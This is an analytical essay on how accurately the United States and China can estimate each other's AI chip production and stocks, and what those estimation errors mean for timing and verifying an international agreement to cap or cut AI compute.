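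In principle, a few American plants could make all the logic dies that inspectors would need to count. The four designers' 345,000 wafers in 2025 come to about 29,000 a month, which is consistent with TSMC's "tens of thousands" for Arizona. But factories in Taiwan could still make the same dies, and inspectors in Arizona could not rule out that they were doing so.

Packaging plants would be more useful to inspect because AI chips take up most of their capacity. But as long as nearly all CoWoS capacity is in Taiwan, a count in the United States would cover only a small part of American output. An offer to let inspectors into plants in the United States would be worth much more to China if most packaging had moved there. TSMC's new plants in Chiayi suggest that this will not happen soon after the first Arizona lines open.

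## Calculating whether the visibility gap widens or narrows

The visibility gap will probably widen in China's favour in percentage terms, because American estimates of Huawei's output are losing precision faster than Chinese estimates of Nvidia's. Measured in computing power, the gap currently favours the United States, because Nvidia makes so much more than Huawei that a 10% error about Nvidia's output is larger than a 50% error about Huawei's. That could change by 2030 if Huawei's output grows very quickly.

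### How errors add up over several years

Leaving aside trade, the formula for a country's stock is:

stock = the sum, over all past years, of (production in that year × share of those chips still in use)

As an example, take the chips that Huawei and Nvidia make from 2025 to 2028, and assume that all of them still work at the end of 2028. In millions of H100-equivalents:

| Year | Huawei | Nvidia |
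|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.54 | 9 |
| 2026 | 0.88 | 23 |
| 2027 | 0.94 | 48 |
| 2028 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Total | 3.4 | 180 |

The figures for 2026 and 2028 are Epoch AI's estimates, and Huawei's figure for 2025 is the midpoint of Epoch AI's range. Nvidia's 2025 figure assumes that its output grows 2.5-fold in 2026. Sales of AI computing power have grown at that rate each year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The 2027 figures assume a constant growth rate between 2026 and 2028.

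Suppose that American estimates of Huawei's yearly output are off by 50% and Chinese estimates of Nvidia's are off by 10%. If every estimate is too low, the errors don't cancel out across years, so the United States misses 1.7 million of Huawei's 3.4 million H100-equivalents and China misses 18 million of Nvidia's 180 million.

Independent errors partly cancel from year to year, just as they do across several fabs. The usual way to combine them is to square them, add them and take the square root. For Huawei this gives:

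√(0.27² + 0.44² + 0.47² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.86 million

That is 26% of Huawei's total. The same calculation for Nvidia gives 11 million, or 6%. Nvidia's error shrinks by a smaller proportion because more than half of its chips come from 2028, so errors in earlier years can't offset much of that year's error. The gap between the two percentages would be about 19 points if the errors were independent, compared with 40 points if they all went in the same direction.

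American errors in estimating Huawei's output will probably repeat from year to year. An analyst who assumes that 25% of CXMT's memory works, when the true figure is 40%, will underestimate Huawei's output every year until better information arrives, as will an analyst who doesn't know about a factory. Several years of data therefore don't help much if the estimates all rest on the same wrong guess. For example, if a 40% error repeats every year and a 30% error varies independently, the combined error is 50% in any single year and still 43% over the four years.

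Trade records can also be wrong in the same direction for years. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An analyst who used only the Malaysian figures would have missed most of this trade, and collecting more Malaysian records would not have corrected the mistake.

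Chinese analysts have a better chance of correcting their errors because Nvidia sometimes announces cumulative totals. In late 2025 Jensen Huang said how many Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped so far, and how many chips from the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100. An announcement like this lets analysts correct several years of estimates at once. Huang's figures left out sales to China, but Beijing has other ways to count those.

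### How retirement limits the error

Old chips eventually fail or become too expensive to run, and errors in counting them then stop mattering. Suppose Huawei makes 1 million H100-equivalents a year and the United States always underestimates this by 50%. If chips were never retired, the number of uncounted chips would grow by 0.5 million every year. If chips last four years, that number stops growing at 2 million, half of a constant stock of 4 million.

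Retirement also adds uncertainty, because outsiders don't know exactly how long chips last. Epoch AI's range is three to six years. Even if outsiders knew that output was a steady 1 million chips a year, the stock could be anywhere from 3 million to 6 million, or 4.5 million plus or minus 33%.

Chip lifespan affects the stock much less when a company's output is growing quickly. If output grows 2.5-fold every year, the last three years account for 94% of all the chips ever made and the last six for more than 99%, so a lifespan of six years instead of three would increase the stock by only about 6%. An outsider therefore needs to know more about when chips are retired to estimate Huawei's stock than to estimate Nvidia's, unless Huawei starts growing at Nvidia's pace. Chinese companies are also short of computing power, which gives them a reason to keep old chips running longer than American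 companies would.

### The gap in 2026

The 10% assumed for China is close to the error outside analysts have achieved. Epoch AI used a revenue model to estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hoppers outside China by October 2025, while Huang put the number at 4 million. That overestimate offset much of the model's 15% underestimate of Blackwells, so its total chip count was only 2% too low. If each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, its estimate of computing power was 7% too low. The test wasn't completely fair, because Epoch AI had used Huang's statement to adjust its Hopper prices. But Beijing can ask Chinese suppliers about their orders, which Epoch AI can't.

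The 50% margin assumed for the United States has less evidence behind it. It starts from the judgement that the public could know Huawei's 2025 output to within about 40%, and increases that margin to allow for the larger share of chips with Chinese memory in 2026.

With these assumptions, the errors for 2026 are:

American error about Huawei = 0.88 million × 50% = 0.44 million

Chinese error about Nvidia = 23 million × 10% = 2.3 million

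China's estimate of Nvidia's output has a percentage error 40 points smaller than the American estimate of Huawei's. But measured in computing power, China's error is about five times as large, because Nvidia produces 26 times as much as Huawei, while the American percentage error is only five times China's. Both measures would favour China only if Nvidia made less than five times as much as Huawei, or if China could estimate Nvidia's output to within 1.9%.

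Whether to measure error as a percentage or as an amount of computing power depends on the question. An inspector needs a small percentage error to check whether a country has scrapped half of its chips, while a government estimating how large a secret project could be needs to know how much computing power it might have missed.

Neither error is large enough to change which company makes more. Within the error ranges, Huawei's output is between 1.7% of Nvidia's (0.44 million H100-equivalents against 25.3 million) and 6.4% (1.32 million against 20.7 million). Epoch AI's own confidence intervals give a maximum of 6%.

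These are the errors that would remain after the year ended, so they don't include forecasting mistakes. The estimate of 23 million relies partly on Nvidia's new Rubin chips, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the quarter that ended in July. If Rubin is late, 23 million will be too high, but Chinese analysts will be able to see that in Nvidia's accounts.

### Epoch AI's estimates for 2028 and 2030

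Keeping the assumed errors at 50% and 10% shows what happens if only output changes:

| Year | Huawei's output | Nvidia's output | American error | Chinese error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.88 million | 23 million | 0.44 million | 2.3 million |
| 2028 | 1 million | 100 million | 0.5 million | 10 million |
| 2030, low end | 12 million | 100 million | 6 million | 10 million |
| 2030, high end | 18 million | 100 million | 9 million | 10 million |

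The two estimates show little growth in Huawei's output between 2026 and 2028 because they cover different chips. The 2026 estimate includes chips with stockpiled, smuggled or slower memory, while the 2028 estimate includes only chips with Chinese HBM. If only chips with Chinese HBM are counted, Huawei's 2026 output is about 0.12 million H100-equivalents, so Epoch AI expects roughly eightfold growth in two years. If Huawei also keeps making the 950PR at its 2026 rate, its 2028 total will be closer to 1.4 million.

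Smuggled memory would add more. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei in 2028 smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply to it. Huawei's output would reach about 11 million H100-equivalents, and an outsider who missed all the smuggling would underestimate it by a factor of 11. Epoch AI calls this much smuggling implausible, since the memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte. At the price the Shenzhen broker quoted in 2026, it would cost about $450 billion.

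The 2030 figures come from a deliberately optimistic scenario for Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese factories will start 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, a chip with no published specifications, and that each generation until then doubles in performance. Other analysts expect China to start 1.4 million memory wafers a month. Scaling Epoch AI's result down in proportion gives 8 to 13 million H100-equivalents.

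Epoch AI has no estimate of Nvidia's output in 2030, so it compares Huawei's 2030 output with Nvidia's 2028 output. In that comparison the American error is almost as large as the Chinese one, and it would be larger if Huawei's output passed 20 million H100-equivalents. But Nvidia's output is unlikely to stop growing for two years. If it kept growing at the pace expected from 2026 to 2028, Nvidia would make about 430 million H100-equivalents in 2030, and a 10% error would be 43 million. The two errors would be close only if Huawei had an exceptionally good few years and Nvidia had two bad ones.

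### What Huawei and Nvidia leave out

Neither company accounts for all of its country's AI chips. The largest omission on the American side is Google, whose chips are much harder to count than Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped Google chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. A full year at that rate would equal 8 million H100s. If outsiders were off by 41%, as they could have been about Google's output early in the year, the error would be 3.3 million H100s, more than the assumed error about Nvidia. Errors about Amazon's and AMD's chips would add to it.

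Nvidia's output also includes chips that never reach the United States. The country acquired 78% of the world's new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on a study by Epoch AI (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). If the same share of Nvidia's chips went to the United States, about 5 million of its 23 million H100-equivalents would go elsewhere.

China's total includes chips from Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba. Epoch AI assumes that these and other Chinese designers will get 35% of CXMT's HBM in 2028. If they got as much computing power per gigabyte as Huawei does, they could make almost 0.5 million H100-equivalents, which is about the same as the assumed error in the American estimate for Huawei that year.

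Smuggled Nvidia chips are a bigger problem for estimates of China's current stock. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all Chinese AI compute at the time. Half the width of that range is about 650,000, which is larger than the uncertainty the 2026 calculation assumes in American estimates of Huawei's annual production.

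A newer figure suggests that the true number is in the upper part of the range. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites SemiAnalysis data showing more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts corresponds to about 1.1 million H100s. The total in H100-equivalents could be higher because newer chips do more work per kilowatt. Some of the chips may have arrived in 2026.

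Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute also vary with what they count. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's data on chip owners. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same database but measures in gigawatts, which gives about 11%. It assumes the share will rise to around 15% by 2031. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which is based mainly on customs records, estimates that since 2022 about 10% of AI compute has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States.

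By that last estimate, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, a much smaller lead than Nvidia's 26 to 1 over Huawei in output of computing power. If the United States misjudged China's stock by 50% and China misjudged the American stock by 10%, their errors would equal about 5% and 7% of the world's AI compute, respectively.

### Four ways the two changes could combine

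The speed of Chinese self-sufficiency and the extent of American onshoring can vary separately, which gives four cases for 2030. All of them keep Nvidia's output at 100 million H100-equivalents. The other inputs are:

- **Slow self-sufficiency:** Huawei makes 1 million H100-equivalents, as in Epoch AI's 2028 estimate. The American error stays at 50%, because foreign sellers of tools, parts and photoresist can still provide some checks.
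- **Fast self-sufficiency:** Huawei makes 15 million, the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range. The American error rises to 70%, slightly below the worst-case margin for Huawei's HBM chips in 2027.
- **Partial onshoring:** Most packaging stays in Taiwan and the Chinese error stays at 10%.
- **Complete onshoring:** The Chinese error rises to 15%. Nvidia and TSMC still publish accounts, but China loses the trade records it could check them against.

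All four error rates are assumptions. The combined uncertainty is the sum of the two errors in computing power.

| Self-sufficiency | Onshoring | American error | Chinese error | Percentage gap | Larger error in computing power | Combined uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Partial | 50% (0.5 million) | 10% (10 million) | 40 points | China's, by 9.5 million | 10.5 million |
| Slow | Complete | 50% (0.5 million) | 15% (15 million) | 35 points | China's, by 14.5 million | 15.5 million |
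| Fast | Partial | 70% (10.5 million) | 10% (10 million) | 60 points | America's, by 0.5 million | 20.5 million |
| Fast | Complete | 70% (10.5 million) | 15% (15 million) | 55 points | China's, by 4.5 million | 25.5 million |

Fast Chinese self-sufficiency widens the percentage gap by 20 points, and complete American onshoring narrows it by only 5. If both happen, the gap is 15 points wider than if neither does. Fast self-sufficiency also causes most of the increase in combined uncertainty, mainly because Huawei makes 15 times as many H100-equivalents in the fast cases. It adds 10 million H100-equivalents of uncertainty, of which only 3 million come from the rise in the error of the American estimate from 50% to 70%.

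Onshoring matters more if China wants to know how many chips stay in the United States. The customs study that 何 describes could follow chips to their destinations because Taiwan packages nearly all the advanced ones. If American plants did all the packaging, China would lose those records and its error could reach 23%. Even then, with fast self-sufficiency and complete onshoring, the percentage gap would be 47 points, wider than the 40 points in the first row. The gap would narrow only if the American error rose by less than 13 points.

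### When a narrower gap is worse

The visibility gap can narrow because both countries learn more about each other or because both learn less. Between the first and last rows of the table, the gap between the two countries' errors in estimating each other's computing power narrows from 9.5 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. But both errors grow, and the combined uncertainty more than doubles. Each government could hide more chips and would have more reason to suspect the other of doing so.

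Suppose instead that inspectors could count finished chips at packaging plants in both countries, and that this cut the American error to 10% and the Chinese error to 5%. With the same output as in the last row, the American error would be 1.5 million and the Chinese error 5 million. The difference between them would fall only from 4.5 million to 3.5 million, but the combined uncertainty would fall from 25.5 million to 6.5 million.

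Onshoring can also narrow the percentage gap without improving American estimates of Huawei's output. If China moves slowly toward self-sufficiency, complete American onshoring reduces the gap from 40 points to 35, but only because China knows less about American chips.

### Which assumptions matter most

In the case with fast self-sufficiency and complete onshoring, China's error is 4.5 million larger and the percentage gap is 55 points. Changing one input at a time from that case affects the two gaps very differently.

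| Input | Range | China's error minus America's | Percentage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's output | 100–430 million | 4.5 to 54 million | 55 points |
| Chinese error | 10%–23% | −0.5 to 12.5 million | 60 to 47 points |
| Huawei's output | 1–18 million | 14.3 to 2.4 million | 55 points |
| American error | 50%–74% | 7.5 to 3.9 million | 35 to 59 points |

Nvidia's growth affects the visibility gap measured in computing power far more than anything else does. It has no effect on the gap measured as a percentage, which depends only on how accurately each side can estimate the other's compute. The error in American estimates of Chinese compute matters most to the percentage gap, and it comes mainly from not knowing the yield of CXMT's memory and the share of SMIC's wafers that go into AI chips. Learning either would narrow the percentage gap.

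Counting data centres could limit how far American analysts underestimate China's chip total, even without production data. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites. If analysts had found that share of China's chips, they could not underestimate the total by more than 56%, whatever they believed about Chinese yields. They could still overestimate it, because the count sets only a minimum. The share they have found in China may be well below 44%.

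## Whether the change favours agreeing early

Foreign companies sold the memory in nearly all the AI chips that Huawei made up to 2025, but they will have records for very little of the memory in chips it makes from 2027 on. If China declared its chips now, other governments could check much of the declaration against those companies' records. By 2030, most of the chips in such a declaration would have no foreign record.

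The argument for agreeing early has four steps:

1. An agreement to limit or cut compute needs a baseline declaration, and either country could leave chips out of its own.
2. Import records still allow a partial check on a Chinese declaration, because they limit how many chips China could have made from imported parts.
3. Chinese factories are adding chips that those records don't cover, and the number grows every year.
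4. A later baseline would therefore depend more on trusting China's own figures.

The argument also applies to American declarations, though less strongly, because Nvidia and TSMC will keep publishing accounts wherever they make the chips.

Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output suggest how quickly uncounted chips could build up. Of Huawei's 2026 chips, 280,000 use memory from counted imports. If all of its 2025 chips do too, the chips with counted memory come to about 0.76 million H100-equivalents across both years. That total will barely grow, because the stockpile of imported memory is running out.

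| End of year | Huawei's output since the start of 2025 | Share with memory from counted imports |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.4 million | 54% |
| 2027 | 2.4 million | 32% |
| 2028 | 3.4 million | 23% |

If China could leave out a tenth of the chips with counted memory and half of the others without outsiders noticing, it could hide about 0.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 1.4 million at the end of 2028. Both fractions are assumptions, but this amount would grow under any similar ones.

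China would also have to hide the buildings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that intelligence services can probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents. To keep every site below that size, China would need at least 40 secret data centres for the smaller amount and 140 for the larger one.

### A treaty that relies on a narrow supply chain

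Article VI of that draft treaty would put inspectors in the factories that make AI chips. According to its notes, this is feasible because so few companies are involved at each step. TSMC alone makes around 90% of the most advanced logic dies. The notes mention China's "emerging domestic supply chain" but still describe monitoring as quite feasible. A version on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It makes the same argument without mentioning China's supply chain.

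Much of this reasoning doesn't fit Huawei. The notes suggest that monitors start with HBM, logic dies, packaging and key inputs such as EUV machines. SMIC prints Huawei's dies with immersion DUV machines, so monitoring EUV machines would miss them. According to the notes, inspectors would also recognise AI chips partly by their large amount of HBM. Half of the chips Huawei plans to make in 2026 are 950PRs, which probably have no HBM.

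Negotiators could fix these details by adding immersion scanners and broadening the definition of an AI chip. Article VI would also stop production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor, and let the United States and China jointly cap yearly output. But inspectors can only stop production at factories they know about, and finding every factory gets harder as China builds more of them with Chinese tools.

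The paper also argues against waiting. It says large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but governments may build them once they understand what superintelligence would mean for their power. It adds that hardware will be harder to track as it spreads.

### How much a 5% error matters

Some supporters of a deal don't think counting chips would be a serious obstacle. They expect each country's intelligence agencies to be able to estimate the other's total to within 5%, because neither side is likely to start hiding chips until late, so ordinary records will exist. Each government could also prove its own total during negotiations.

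Sceptics reply that public estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by about 50%, and that agencies may do no better than independent researchers in the next few years. China might reasonably distrust documents written by American chipmakers, and the United States might distrust Chinese ones. The sceptics also point out that a 5% error can be too large. If a country misses 5% of its rival's chips and the rival destroys 90% of its stock, the rival will have 50% more chips than intended.

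Suppose the rival has 1 million chips and the agreement lets it keep 100,000. If it also has 50,000 that nobody counted, it ends up with 150,000, which is 50% too many. The result is slightly different if the agreement tells it to destroy 90% of what it declares. It then declares 950,000, keeps 95,000 of those and has 145,000 in all, or 45% too many. For this second kind of agreement, the general formula is:

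excess = share missed × cut ÷ (1 − cut)

| Share of chips missed | Excess after a 20% cut | Excess after a 50% cut | Excess after a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 5% | 45% |
| 10% | 3% | 10% | 90% |
| 30% | 8% | 30% | 270% |
| 50% | 13% | 50% | 450% |

A modest cut would work even with poor estimates. If the United States missed half of China's chips, a 20% cut would leave China with only 13% more chips than intended, but a 90% cut would leave it with five and a half times as many as intended.

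The same percentage error also matters more to China than to the United States, because the American stock is much larger. By Epoch AI's customs-based estimate, about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10% in China. If both countries cut their stocks by 90%, they would keep 7.2% and 1% of the original world total. If China had missed 5% of the American chips before the cuts, the uncounted chips would equal 3.6% of that total, more than three times what China had left. China would therefore need a very accurate count of American chips before it could safely accept a deep cut of the same percentage for both countries.

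A cap on new production avoids this multiplication. If each country were allowed to make 1 million H100-equivalents a year and one of them secretly made 50,000 more, it would exceed the cap by 5%. Chips left out of the baseline would still give a country an advantage, but the advantage would be limited to those chips and would shrink as they wore out.

Enforcing a cap depends on finding all the factories. A secret plant starting 10,000 HBM wafers a month could supply enough memory for about 190,000 H100-equivalents a year. If the cap were 1 million a year, that would let the country exceed it by 19%, but if the cap were 100,000, the country could make almost three times the permitted number. So a high cap could still work after import records are lost, but a low one would need inspectors in the factories.

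### Whether inspectors could reconstruct the numbers later

Chinese companies will keep business records whether or not foreign governments can see them. SMIC has to track how many wafers it starts, packaging firms have to track how many chips pass their tests, and Huawei has to send invoices. If the two countries reached an agreement in 2030, inspectors could compare these records with one another and with the factories' electricity bills. A government could easily change one set of records, but it would be much harder to change every set so that they still matched.

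However, all the companies would answer to the government under inspection, which could order them to alter or destroy their files. Companies also discard old records for ordinary reasons. Today Samsung's order book might contradict a false entry about memory, but no record outside China would contradict a false entry about CXMT's memory. Records made before anyone expected an audit are the most believable, so the two governments would gain a lot by preserving them now.

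Old chips lose their value, which is a second reason to doubt the need for haste. If chips last three to six years, nearly all those missing from a 2028 baseline would be out of use by 2034. Inspectors who counted all new production from 2028 would by then have an accurate total, even if the baseline was poor. The two countries could start with a cap, wait for the uncounted chips to go out of use, and then make deeper cuts.

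This would work if both sides could safely wait, but the ageing of chips helps less than it seems to. The Chinese chips with the best foreign records are also the oldest, so they will go out of use first. An agreement could also make chips lose value more slowly. Companies usually replace working chips because better ones come out, and the draft treaty would ban research into more powerful designs, so old chips would stay useful until they broke. The paper also argues that old chips still matter as new ones are produced, because a secret project needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the total that is.

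The strongest objection to the argument for agreeing early is that the countries could use inspections. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technical tools that don't exist yet. Inspectors could count chips in data centres and install cameras to check that the chips stayed there, and they could start as soon as the two countries agreed. At a packaging plant, they could count new chips more accurately than outsiders could estimate them from memory sales.

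Countries have accepted similar arrangements before. The 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles allowed inspections at former missile factories for 13 years. Taiwan need not be an obstacle to inspecting American chip production. It is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The paper that sets out the draft treaty suggests something similar for Taiwan's chip factories.

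But inspectors can only count what they are allowed to see, and they can't watch chips that a factory shipped two years earlier. To find undeclared sites, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Whistleblowing should work better for an advanced chip factory, which needs many skilled workers and suppliers, than for a warehouse of finished chips, which needs very few.

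A late agreement could therefore still work, but it would need more intrusive inspections than an early one to give the same confidence, and both governments would have to accept them.

### Whether either government would want to agree now

China might prefer to bargain once it depends less on foreign suppliers. Washington can now threaten to cut off machines and parts, and a treaty could lock in the American lead. Article VIII of the draft treaty would restrict research into better ways of making AI chips, so China would have to stop trying to catch up while still several years behind. Beijing has also shown that it will accept fewer chips now to build its own industry. When Washington offered to allow sales of advanced chips in December 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit purchases and exclude the chips from domestic subsidies, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls,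 U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025).

Whether China should wait depends on the kind of limit the agreement would set. Equal percentage cuts would preserve the American lead, so China has good reason to put them off. An equal cap on production would shrink that lead. If each country could make at most 1 million H100-equivalents a year, Nvidia's estimated 2026 output would have to fall by about 96%, while Huawei's 880,000 would already be under the limit. China would gain more from such a cap now than after several years of American growth, but Washington would probably refuse it for the same reason.

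The United States may prefer to keep its lead. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). At a meeting in Shenzhen in November, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

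A lead in chips may not give Washington as much time as it hopes. The paper presenting the draft treaty estimated in 2025 that if American companies stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. American AI companies face the same problem with one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 of their employees signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging that no single company could realistically slow down by itself.

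Washington could also exchange chip counts without giving up any of its lead. It would reveal little about Nvidia, whose output outsiders can already estimate to within about 10%, and would learn far more about Huawei. That would be a poor deal for China unless it got something else in return. Washington could offer figures that China can't easily estimate, such as the number of chips Google and Amazon have made, or relax some export controls.

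The controls are a further obstacle, because Chinese companies hide their links to Huawei partly to avoid American sanctions. Washington could use an accurate list of Huawei's suppliers to choose whom to sanction next, so Beijing would probably want a promise that American officials would not use it that way.

### How the dates compare

The AI Futures Project, whose lithography forecast points to the mid-2030s, also forecasts AI progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, every author expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A year earlier, the draft treaty's paper cited independent experts' forecasts for AI that could automate AI research, with median dates between 2028 and 2033.

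| Change | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Most HBM in Huawei's new chips no longer counted | 2027 |
| Total Chinese-made HBM passes the 13 million imported stacks | End of 2027 to mid-2028 |
| Advanced packaging for leading American AI chips in Arizona | 2028 |
| Factories use Chinese scanners for 7 nm chips in volume | Mid-2030s, though a few slow machines could matter sooner |
| AI can replace the best AI researchers | 2027 on the shortest of these forecasts, 2028 to 2033 on the others |

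These dates are linked. The mid-2030s forecast for lithography leaves out help from AI. If AI can replace top researchers in 2027, it may also help Chinese engineers design light sources and lenses. The scanner count could then lose its value much earlier than the table indicates.

**If the 2027 forecast is right,** the loss of import records is a minor reason to hurry. At the end of 2027, about a third of Huawei's output since 2025 would still contain memory that had been counted, and nearly all of China's immersion scanners would still be imports. The danger from AI itself would be a much better reason to agree quickly. Negotiators would have to rely on existing methods, because new technical tools would come too late. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one promising device, a secure processor that monitors an AI chip, would take up to two years to design and test before anyone could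 fit it to existing chips. The draft treaty allows 120 days even for a simple inventory.

**If powerful AI arrives between 2028 and 2033,** the argument for an early count is strongest. Most Chinese chips in use then will date from 2027 or later, when foreign companies will no longer have records of the memory in them. A government that waited for clear signs of danger would have to negotiate with much worse information than it had in 2026. A baseline count from 2026 or 2027, updated regularly, would avoid most of this problem.

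**If it takes until the late 2030s,** a list of today's chips will be almost useless, since nearly all of them will have worn out. Lists of scanners and factories would be more useful. China has been buying immersion scanners since 2012, and they can stay in use far longer than AI chips. Governments would also have more time to develop better inspection tools, and less reason to accept intrusive inspections in the meantime.

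Views about the speed of AI progress also affect US thinking on chip sales. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* discusses an argument that the United States should tighten export controls if AI is accelerating toward superintelligence, and suggests that looser controls may be right if it isn't. More exports would restore some foreign sales records, so the United States would see Chinese compute best when it felt the least need to. If it expected superintelligence soon, it would tighten controls and lose those records sooner.

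### What the two governments are discussing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing calls them the AI Dialogue. The two governments' descriptions, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are otherwise nearly identical.

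The talks have so far concerned AI models more than chips. Before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in control, but he didn't mention chip counts. Two days before the summit, public statements had not explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

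Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Both governments can make such a promise without knowing how many chips the other has.

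Washington tightened restrictions on AI chip exports just before the meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new restrictions as a test of the improved relationship. The leaders are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

AI developers have asked for more. In the July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", they urged Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development. They also wanted the government to help build the tools for it, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. According to the statement, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the statement, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

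Some of the tools are already in testing. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo describes its own pilot, in which devices copy the traffic between chips in a rack of Nvidia H200s. Inspectors could repeat part of the declared work on other computers and check whether the results matched. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such tools and publishes its findings.

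These tools would help inspectors check what known chips are doing, but they can't reveal chips in an undeclared building. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task. They also expect that people will be able to get around the tools until researchers make substantial progress. If Washington answers the July appeal by paying only for devices that monitor known chips, it will still need a way to count the rest.

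### What an early declaration could record

A first agreement could require the two countries to exchange information without limiting what either could build. The paper on the draft treaty proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures of this general kind. The exchange would be most useful if it covered things that outsiders can check now but may not be able to in a few years.

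| Record | What outsiders could compare it with | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, by model, site and serial number | Sellers' accounts, satellite images and inspections | Chips at undeclared sites |
| Lithography scanners, by serial number and factory | ASML's and Nikon's sales and service records | Scanners made in China |
| HBM purchases and remaining stock | Samsung's, SK Hynix's and Micron's order books | Smuggled and Chinese-made memory |
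| Packaging plants and their output | Purchases of foreign tools and materials | Undeclared plants |
| Factory logs of wafer starts and yields | Electricity use, material purchases and phone sales | Entries that were false from the start |

The draft treaty would require each country to list the location, type and number of its chips, with serial numbers where they exist, and to update the list every 90 days. It would count broken chips as working until inspectors confirmed their destruction, so nobody could report a chip as scrap and keep using it. The list should also include finished dies and the large number of chips still in production.

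Serial numbers would let inspectors test the list with a small sample. If 5% of a country's chips were missing from it, and inspectors checked 60 chips at random, the chance of finding at least one unlisted chip would be:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

This test works only if the unlisted chips are mixed in with the listed ones. A country that kept all its unlisted chips at a secret site would pass. But the list would still be useful, because any unlisted chip that later turned up in a repair shop or a smuggler's luggage would be evidence of a false declaration.

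China has fewer than 400 immersion scanners, so a complete list would be short. ASML could confirm nearly every entry, and its engineers could confirm where many of the machines are. If China also listed Aishengna's domestic machines as they were built, inspectors would not have to search for dozens later. The United States would have to list the machines in American factories too. Taiwan's cooperation would matter as long as most American chips were made there.

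**Memory.** The 13 million HBM stacks that China imported allow an unusually good check, because every stack has to be somewhere:

stacks bought = stacks in chips + stacks lost in packaging + stacks left over

Suppose China left 200,000 of Huawei's 910Cs off its list. Each contains eight memory stacks, and if a fifth of packages fail, Huawei would have used 2 million stacks to make them. China would have to show inspectors 2 million unused stacks or explain what had happened to them. It could claim that more packages had failed, but the packaging plants' test results should show whether that was true. The check will get weaker as Huawei's customers scrap old chips and Chinese memory replaces the imports.

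The list of packaging plants would give the number of chips that pass final testing at each one every month. At first, most of the important plants for American chips would be in Taiwan. If the list existed before packaging moved to Arizona, China could follow the move without relying on the customs records that onshoring would remove.

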